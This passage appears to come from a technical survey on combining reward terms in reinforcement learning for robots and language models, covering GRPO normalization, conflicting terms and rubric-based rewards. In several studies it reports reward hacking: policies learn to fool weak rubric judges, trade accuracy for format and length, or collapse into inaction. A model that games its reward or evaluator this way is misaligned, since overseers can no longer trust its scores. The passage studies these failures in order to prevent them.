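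Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested both forms on a simulated running robot. They started with eight basic terms and added three shaping terms, for upright posture, body height and leg position. The potential-based versions made learning only marginally faster than the ordinary ones, but they were easier to tune because the results depended much less on the weights. The discounted formula made training unstable, so the researchers set γ to 1 in the shaping terms, which strictly speaking gives up the guarantee.

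### How many terms a robot needs

Some of the longest lists of reward terms are written for walking robots. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that developers of humanoid robots have often used 20 or more terms, including detailed ones for posture, joint angles and foot placement. Lists of medium length remain common. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) uses about 14 terms for a humanoid, and *CARO* (2026) uses 14 for a four-legged robot.

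Only two of the terms in *CARO* express the task, which is to match a commanded speed and turning rate. A third rewards longer steps, and the other 11 penalize faults such as slipping feet, jerky control and high torque. The weights range from 10 for exceeding a joint's limits to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. The quantities have different units and typical sizes, so a smaller weight doesn't mean a less important term, and long lists are hard to tune by inspection.

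Seo and colleagues added a reward term only if training needed it and ended up with fewer than ten. Their terms reward matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting the feet to a suitable height and not falling. They penalize extreme joint positions, badly placed feet, a tilted torso and abrupt changes in control. Two humanoid models learned to walk on rough ground and withstand pushes in 15 minutes of training on one graphics card. The same terms worked with three training algorithms. Seo and colleagues report that using fewer terms sped up the search for good settings.

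Some of the specification moved from the reward terms to other parts of training. An attempt ends when anything except a foot touches the ground, which largely replaces a collision penalty. Mirrored training data encourages a symmetrical walk, and the penalties become heavier as the robot learns to stay upright for longer. The experiments show that fewer than ten terms can be enough, but they compare algorithms rather than long and short lists of terms, so they don't show that the shorter list produces a better walk.

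Constraints are another way to avoid tuning weights. A reward term usually keeps rewarding further improvement, whereas a constraint stops mattering once the policy satisfies it. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) removes the reward function and defines a task, such as making a robot with six wheeled legs stand up, as a set of constraints. The algorithm adjusts the constraints' weights automatically, using a method that generally raises a weight while the policy violates the constraint and lowers it afterwards. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the reward terms but changes their weights during training as the robot gets closer to a limit. The developer still has to choose the limits, but a maximum tilt in degrees is easier to judge than a weight.

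The number of reward terms needed also depends on the robot's body. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* describes a six-legged robot that learned to walk in the real world within 20 minutes. Speed was its only reward term, which was enough because its extra legs kept it from falling. A four-legged robot also needed a term for orientation and a separate policy for getting up.

### Removing one robot term at a time

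*Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied a task in which a robot rolls an injured person over. It removed each reward term in turn, retrained the policy and tested it 100 times on each of five body models. Without the penalty on force, the raw reward rose, but the robot pushed much harder. Someone who looked only at the raw reward would have removed the term that made the robot gentle. Without the smoothness penalty, the safety figures were similar, but the robot completed the task less often and changed its force abruptly enough to hurt a patient.

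*RuN* (2025) found that reward terms for a humanoid robot served different purposes. Removing the reward for matching human joint positions ruined the robot's movement quality. Without the task reward, the robot imitated human movement better but failed at the task.

A reward term can look useless because the test doesn't measure its purpose. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, point out that some of their terms exist to make a four-legged robot move naturally. They measured torque as a stand-in for energy use, which is itself only a stand-in for natural movement. Their robot also exceeded its commanded speed by 41% on average, probably because another term rewarded it for heading towards the next goal. Removing terms one at a time can also mislead when two of them overlap, since either may be enough to keep the torso level.

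### What GRPO loses when it adds rewards together

Language-model developers usually add the reward terms first and then let GRPO normalize the totals. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show what this loses when there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the answers have totals of 0 and 1, their advantages are -0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer now earns both rewards. (These figures divide the squared deviations by one less than the number of answers.)

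GDPO normalizes each reward separately, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. Before rescaling, total rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of -0.71 and 0.71, while totals of 0 and 2 give -1.41 and 1.41.

GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. When three answers each earn exactly one of the two rewards, the normalized rewards differ between answers, but each answer's two normalized rewards are exact opposites. With equal weights they add up to zero for every answer, as in GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues use this example but write that GDPO would give the answers non-zero advantages.

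Separate normalization also changes how much each reward counts. Suppose one of eight answers earns the first reward and four earn the second. The standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.5, so the first reward counts about 1.5 times as much on that prompt, even if the developer weighted them equally. That may be desirable if the rare reward is for a correct answer, but not if it is for an odd format.

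In the first experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to call external software tools. The reward for using the right format was 0 or 1, and the reward for making the correct call ranged from -3 to 3. The table gives test results in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
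| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Leaving out the division keeps totals of 1 and 2 distinct, but the model never learned the format, probably because the division had amplified the smaller format reward. When all answers to a prompt scored the same for correctness, the division scaled a difference in format up to a full-size update. Without it, format differences stayed small compared with differences in correctness, which had a range six times as wide.

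The second experiment added a length reward of 1 for answers within 4,000 tokens to mathematics training. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
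| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only for short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the plain length reward, both methods made the model less accurate than before training. Making that reward depend on a correct answer helped more than changing the normalization. Lowering the reward's weight was much less effective. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, because writing a short answer is much easier than solving the problem.

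The third experiment is the most direct test of adding another term. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to write programs, rewarding it for passing tests and for length, then repeated the training with an extra reward for code that runs without errors. These figures are percentages averaged over the paper's four sets of programming problems.

| Method | Number of rewards | Tests passed | Programs with errors | Answers over the limit |
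|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 60.9 | 21.0 | 12.3 |
| GRPO | 3 | 61.9 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| GDPO | 2 | 63.4 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| GDPO | 3 | 62.0 | 12.8 | 12.1 |

Adding the third reward, which measured errors, cut the share of programs with errors by about seven percentage points but hardly changed how many tests the programs passed. Presumably many programs that used to crash now run but give wrong results. GDPO's lead in tests passed also disappeared.

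Adding terms worked better when each covered a different part of quality. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained models to describe images using rewards for correctness, completeness and good writing, combining them as GDPO does. Another method, which optimized captions for answering questions, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on that task by 12.6 points but lowered its score in comparisons of whole captions by 16.6. Its captions also tripled in length. The three-reward model gained only 5.0 points on questions but 30.2 in the comparisons. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the added terms don't account for all of the difference.

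### When a tiny weight has full force

Under GRPO, a small weight does not keep a doubtful term's effect small if all answers tie on the main reward, as with the politeness item in the landlord letters. Suppose every attempt at a task fails and earns the same reward *C*, and attempt *i* also earns *sᵢ* from a second term with weight λ. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(C+\lambda s_i)-(C+\lambda\bar{s})}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

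where *s̄* is the mean of the second term and σₛ its standard deviation. The weight cancels, so a weight of 0.001 has the same effect as a weight of 1. Only a weight of zero, or one so small that other differences or the constant in the denominator take over, makes the term harmless.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested an added reward term on language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Agents earned 10 points for completing a task. They also predicted what they would observe next and earned λ times any change in the accuracy of their predictions. With λ at 0.1, the prediction rewards could add at most 0.1 points per episode, or 1% of the reward for success. These rewards resemble potential-based shaping, but the potential depends on the policy's own predictions, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't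 apply.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 | 0–1% |
| Prediction reward, each reward normalized separately | 31.2% |
| Prediction reward, groups with no success left out | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% |

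The collapsed agents predicted perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed nothing. They had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. In groups without a success, the division had scaled advantages of about 0.1 up to between 5 and 9. Neither reducing the weight to zero nor removing the division reversed the collapse.

All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the ordinary division collapsed, across three model sizes. The gaps between the milder versions are less certain, because most had only one run and trained for a quarter of the usual length. In the last two rows, the prediction reward added nothing even when it caused no collapse.

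Removing the division fixed Wang's agents, but in the tool-calling experiment it stopped the model from learning the format. Both results came from the same amplification. When all sampled answers tie on the main reward, the second term effectively becomes the whole reward, so the outcome depends on what a policy would do if trained on that term alone. A policy trained only on format would write well-formed answers, while one trained only on predictability would do nothing. Before training, a developer can ask what a policy would do if trained only on the new term. They can also count how often all sampled answers tie on the main reward.

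In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalize specific bad actions, such as deleting files, that the final outcome doesn't reveal. The penalty is meant to distinguish between attempts with the same outcome. If all attempts fail but only some delete files, the policy can still learn from the difference. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. But when Li and Shi trained with the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They recommend penalizing harmful actions but never a lack of progress, and rewarding the permitted alternative.

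### Terms that pull in different directions

Reward terms can conflict even when each one rewards something useful. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because gains in the other terms more than compensated. The policy had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earned two of the three points. As these answers took over, few groups contained a correct one, so the model had little to relearn accuracy from.

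Their remedy, AMRP, changes the weights during training. A term gains weight if its average is below that of the others, if it varies a lot, or if it has stopped improving. The table gives average results in percent for Qwen3-4B on three mathematics tests.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
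| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Fixed weights produced the highest average score but the lowest math accuracy. AMRP raised accuracy by 23 points over fixed weights but scored about 24 points lower on format and 25 lower on length. If a term lags or varies because its judge is unreliable, AMRP would also give that term more weight when it should get less.

Some earlier work used limits instead of adjusting weights according to progress. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues studied combinations of reward models and found that raising a reward model's score past a certain point made the answers worse. That point depended on how the reward models correlated. They used constraints to keep each score from passing that point, much as the later robot methods limit tilt.

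Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, let the developer name one primary reward. They normalize the primary and secondary rewards separately. If the two advantages have the same sign, the method adds them as usual. If they conflict, it shrinks the primary advantage without reversing it:

$$A = A_{\text{pri}}\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right)\right]$$

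Here α is the weight of the secondary reward, and the formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a correct answer has a primary advantage of 0.5 and, because it is long, a secondary advantage of -2. With α at 0.5, an ordinary weighted sum gives -0.5, so training discourages the correct answer. The new rule gives about 0.02, which barely encourages the answer but keeps it above every answer with a negative primary advantage. Yuan, Diao and colleagues report that the rule achieved the best results on the primary reward across several subjects and models, and results at or near the best on the secondary reward.

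The rule offers no protection when all answers in a group tie on the primary reward. Every primary advantage is then zero, so the secondary reward alone determines the ranking, and the final division by the group's standard deviation cancels α. The GRPO version therefore has the same weakness that the Dark Room experiments showed.

### Terms that overlap

When two reward terms rise and fall together, adding them counts what they share twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) measured this in tool calling. With two, three and four rewards, overlap between them accounted for 34%, 49% and 57% of the variation in the sum. Much of the overlap arose because the rewards for format, length and structure counted only if the answer had earned something for accuracy, a condition used to remedy conflict between rewards.

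Olaleye and colleagues' method uses whitening, a transformation that turns correlated quantities into uncorrelated ones, and then applies the developer's weights. It reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, by nearly 4%. With three rewards, held-out accuracy was slightly lower than GDPO's, a difference that could be chance. With four, it was 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, but they evaluated only two runs. Shen and colleagues' correction for overlapping rubric items raised held-out scores, so accounting for overlap can help.

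Whitening can also turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards weighted *a* and *b*, where *a* is larger, this happens to the second reward when their correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment designed so that accuracy and format were almost the same, their correlation reached about 0.98. The method then gave format a weight of about -2, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Removing a near-duplicate term is safer than correcting for it automatically.

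Developers sometimes create overlap on purpose by combining several reward models trained to predict the same preferences into an ensemble, hoping that the models' errors will differ. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some of their errors. Later panels of language-model judges had the same limitation.

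### Comparing answers without a total

A more radical remedy is to stop adding rewards together. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces POLPO, a method that ranks one answer above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. If each answer passes a check that the other fails, POLPO leaves the pair unranked. Training makes the policy more likely to produce rankings that agree with the known comparisons, regardless of how they order the unranked pairs.

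One test of POLPO used a small programming task. A program had to print "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and each of 60 inputs was a separate check. For each of three pairs of numbers, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in all five runs, after about 100,000 sampled programs. GRPO with a reward for the share of checks passed reached that level in three of five runs for two of the pairs and in one of five for the third, even with up to 512,000 programs. GRPO with a reward only for passing every check never reached it.

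A policy can score well on average and still miss a requirement, as happened with 3 and 11. Only one number up to 60 is a multiple of both, which is 33. After 153,600 programs, the policy trained on the share of checks passed met 98.07% of the checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right, compared with 99.28% for POLPO.

Yamashita and colleagues also report more fully correct programs on ordinary coding tasks. But the method has less to learn from as a list of unrelated criteria grows. If two answers each meet *K* independent criteria half the time, the chance that one ranks above the other is

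$$2\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^K-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K\right]$$

One method ranks an answer above another only if it passes every criterion the other passes and at least one more. If each answer has an independent 50% chance of passing each criterion, the chance that two answers can be ranked is 59% with three criteria, 11% with ten and 0.04% with thirty. Eight answers form 28 pairs, of which about three could be ranked with ten criteria and usually none with thirty. The method therefore suits short lists, or software tests that tend to pass and fail together, better than a long rubric of unrelated items.

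## Checking the trained model and revising the list

A trained model can score well but answer badly because the judge credits things the answers don't contain, or because the list of criteria leaves out something important. A developer needs to know which happened, because a better judge fixes wrong credit but only a change to the reward specification fixes an omission. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to tell the two causes apart.

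### Same rubric, better judges

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with rubrics from a public collection. In each subject, they trained one policy using scores from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another using scores from a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to 300 new prompts. Because the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, any gap between their scores comes from differences in how they judge.

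Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it at one check but did not credit it at the check before.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

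The exploitation rate can rise even when a policy is not learning to fool its judge. Suppose the judge wrongly credits six new criteria in every interval, while the number the policy really learns to meet falls from ten to two. The rate then rises from 38% to 75%. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which is stronger evidence that the policy was learning to fool the judge, because it means wrong credit was accumulating. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

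A language model sorted the 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things. In 35%, it credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a point that was related but different. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were almost the same. Splitting an item such as "asks for the deposit back and states the amount" into two should therefore help with either judge.

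The 15–21% figure may understate the accuracy of the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate test against medical experts' verdicts, it did about as well as the panel members, so the panel may have been wrong in some of its rejections.

### Same judges, no rubric

For the second comparison, the panel judged pairs of answers to 500 medical prompts. In each pair, one answer came from the policy trained with the strong judge and the other from the model before training. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

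| Quality, rated without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one.

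The instructions for the judges without a rubric favored shorter answers. They included a rating for conciseness and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. The factual correctness score depended on the number of errors, so an answer twice as long with the same error rate would score lower. Answers nearly tripled in length during training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the criteria that reward content tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher share of false claims. The lower rating is fair because a patient who reads the longer answer encounters more errors, but it doesn't show that a larger share of the model's claims became false.

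Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance between runs. The main pattern did appear in all four runs, and wrong credit from the weak judge grew by similar amounts in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### Criteria that reward content and criteria that forbid faults

To explain why rubric scores and overall quality diverged, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items as presence-based, meaning they reward an answer for containing something, or absence-based, meaning they require the content to be correct or something to be left out. Presence-based items carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based items 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

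| What the item checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
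| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

After training, the policy met 42.5% of presence-based criteria, up from 27.6%, but its rate on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without understanding the case.

Giving absence-based items more weight may not be enough. A yes-or-no item that forbids errors penalizes an answer only once, so further errors don't lower its score on that item. The original model already failed about 64% of these items by weight. A developer could have the judge count false statements and subtract points for each. Rewarding the share of claims that are true would be riskier, because a policy could raise that share by padding the answer with obvious truths.

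Penalties can also give the policy a reason to add text. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions to their rubric-writing model allow a pitfall item to begin with either "Recommends" or "Does not mention". A "Does not mention" item penalizes an omission, so a developer who measures the balance of a list should count it as presence-based.

On HealthBench prompts, where physicians' rubrics give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, and judges without a rubric preferred the original model in about 57% of the pairs they decided. The smaller fall can't be credited to the rubrics' better balance, because Mahmoud and colleagues tested the same policy on different prompts and did not train one on the more balanced rubrics.

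### Missing penalties or a bad sum

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave important faults unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explicitly disputes this explanation and blames the weighted sum, which lets high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others.

Mahmoud and colleagues show that the judge's errors are not the whole explanation, since strong judges using the rubric still preferred answers that they rated worse without it. Their experiment can't separate the effects of missing penalties from those of summation, because every run combined both. They never changed the rubric, and they describe their evidence about its structure as correlational.

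*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed one thing at a time, with three training runs per version. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the rule for combining verdicts matters. The list itself may still have been inadequate, because the grouped version scored 19 points below the untrained model.

The paper also gives some support to the other explanation, noting that no criterion forbade a needless high-risk test. Adding such a test to the untrained model's answers lowered the reward by 5.8 points when the criteria were grouped and rewritten with failure clauses. When the criteria were grouped but kept their original wording, the reward fell by only 1.4 points, little more than the change from a paraphrase. An explicit penalty can therefore change what the reward encourages. It is less clear whether it changes the trained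 policy, because removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by an amount that could be due to chance.

A cleaner test would vary the penalties and the rule for combining verdicts separately. People who had not seen the test criteria would write the penalties, and the researchers would train policies with and without them, both with verdicts summed and with verdicts combined in groups. Until someone runs that test, a developer can diagnose individual failures by checking whether the list covers the fault in the answer. If no item mentions it, the list needs a new criterion. If an item does mention it and the answer still earned a high score, the problem is in the weights or the combining rule.

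### Adding criteria during training

Writing penalties in advance is hard, as the unsuccessful pitfall items of Gunjal and colleagues showed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a method that adds criteria after faults appear in the policy's answers. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy, and the other from either the starting model or the policy one step earlier. The language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria per prompt to human-written rubrics that average 10 items for general prompts and 18 for scientific ones.

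In one example, the original rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide rewards only the fact that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets full marks, and so does one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers can produce a criterion for each difference.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Let *g*<sub>U</sub> be the training update that the true reward would produce and *g*<sub>R</sub> the update that the rubric produces. Then

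$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{i\ \text{missing}}|w_i|$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's answer probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The sum is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding one of them lowers the limit on the error. The result assumes that every criterion already on the list belongs there, has the right weight and is judged correctly. A mistaken criterion creates an error that the formula doesn't include.

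The method improved results by up to 8% over training on the original rubrics alone, on tests that included none of the added criteria. The revised rubrics were also longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of when the criteria were written from the effect of how many there were. Writing eight extra criteria before training might have produced some of the gain.

*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a research assistant that searches the web and must support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence. Writing some criteria during training is attractive for this task because the sources a good answer should use may be unknown until the policy has searched for them.

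### Finding failures before training

A developer can also look for failures without training a policy, by using answers from other models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the most useful answers for this purpose are very good ones. Training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model leads, in theory, to a policy that gives each answer *y* a probability of

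$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β at 1, about 15% of the trained policy's answers come from the tenth that the reward ranks highest. With β at 0.1, about 63% do. The longer and harder training pushes, the more the result depends on whether the rubric can rank answers that are already good.

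Their method scores a pool of answers with the current rubric, takes the two best, and prompts a language model to add or refine criteria that tell them apart. The table shows results in medicine for Qwen3-8B-Base. Its last column shows how often the rubric ranked two strong answers in the same order as GPT-4.1, counting ties as wrong.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench | Agreement on strong answers |
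|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so the HealthBench scores are more independent evidence. They rose by five points even though the policy's own failures were never examined. In longer runs, quality still declined eventually, but much later with the most refined rubrics.

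Comparing weaker answers also helped, producing more of the new penalties and most of the corrections to outright errors. Comparing strong answers more often led to splitting complex criteria and raising standards of evidence. Only 6.6% of refinements introduced a penalty, so this method alone is unlikely to correct a list dominated by presence-based criteria.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures more directly. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France and then placing it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

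Accuracy at picking the better of two answers was 77.1% with the revised rubrics and 70.1% with the first drafts. It was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a flawed answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. Writing a bad answer that passes the rubric is therefore a better way to improve it than asking a model what the rubric lacks.

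On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, while accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, so most of the benefit must have come from rewording or replacing criteria. The gains in training were smaller. Qwen3-4B scored 76.5% on BiGGen Bench before training, 77.3% after training with the first-draft rubrics, and 78.7% after training with the revised ones.

### Does the timing matter?

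No experiment has yet compared adding criteria before training with adding the same criteria after a failure, with everything else equal. *RARE*, the study of script-writing models, came close by comparing an old rubric with a revised one from the same checkpoints. It shows that updating a rubric helps when the rubric no longer distinguishes between answers, but not whether the same update would have worked from the start.

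In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested the final rubric from the start. Their method alternates between training the policy and revising the rubric. After each training stage, it shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria the policy often fails and clarifies ambiguous wording. It accepts new wording only if the change improves agreement with reference verdicts on 20 held-out cases and a reviewer confirms that the requirement is unchanged. During training on HealthBench, it revised 45% of the criteria.

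The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard and the related Qwen3-VL-4B's score on a test about dental X-rays.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary GRPO, fixed rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Final revised rubric, used from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Full method, rubric revised during training | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Retraining on the final rubric recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's gains and did worse than ordinary training. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions matters, because an untrained model may learn the wrong things first from a rubric adjusted to a policy's late errors.

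The evidence for that explanation is thin. Each result comes from one training run. The full method also includes checks that an answer contains the evidence for each credit, and extra questions about the answer's content. If the retraining left these out, that would explain part of the gap. When Fan and Yoon froze the rubric's wording and weights but kept the rest of the method, the scores fell to 9.85 and 21.95, close to those for the final rubric. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard without any revision, slightly above the full method.

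A developer who adds a criterion after seeing a failure knows that the failure occurs, but by then the policy may already have learned the bad habit. It makes sense to catch predictable faults before training, by writing bad answers that pass the existing criteria, and to reserve later additions for faults that appear in the policy's own answers.

### Scoring a random part of the list

Yang, Guo and colleagues leave the rubric unchanged, but their method, Rubric Dropout, omits a random share of its items from scoring at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same items, so their rewards remain comparable.

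The idea is to make a shortcut that satisfies one item an unreliable source of reward. Let *f* be the chance of dropping an item and let *δₖ* be an answer's verdict on item *k* minus the group's average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage *u* has

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads its group on a single item of weight 4, and another leads by the same margin on each of four items of weight 1. Their expected advantages are equal, but the noise in the first answer's advantage is twice as large. Improving on many items therefore gives training a steadier signal. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not a proven mechanism.

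They trained on medical and science prompts and tested on out-of-distribution prompts from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The table gives each 8-billion-parameter policy's best score and its average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Items dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
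| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout of rubric items raised scores late in training by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Policies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters mostly gained too, although the best dropout rate varied. Dropping 60% of the items in medicine lowered the late score by 0.5 points, perhaps because too few items remained to cover the important qualities. Giving more weight to the items on which answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Each condition had only one run.

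Dropout hardly changed the best scores in medicine and raised them by about two points in science, so it mainly slowed the later decline. Stopping on time helped more, since the science policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't check often enough to catch the peak.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three items express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar items together, which further improved the late scores in both subjects and at every model size.

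### A procedure for checking and revising

Mahmoud and colleagues propose an easily computed signal for when to stop training. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely those answers become, per token, once the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judge's score did not indicate that training should stop. However, with the strong judge the difference kept shrinking to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The signal can therefore help detect when training has stopped improving the rubric score, but not whether the rubric omits something.

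A fuller check takes these steps.

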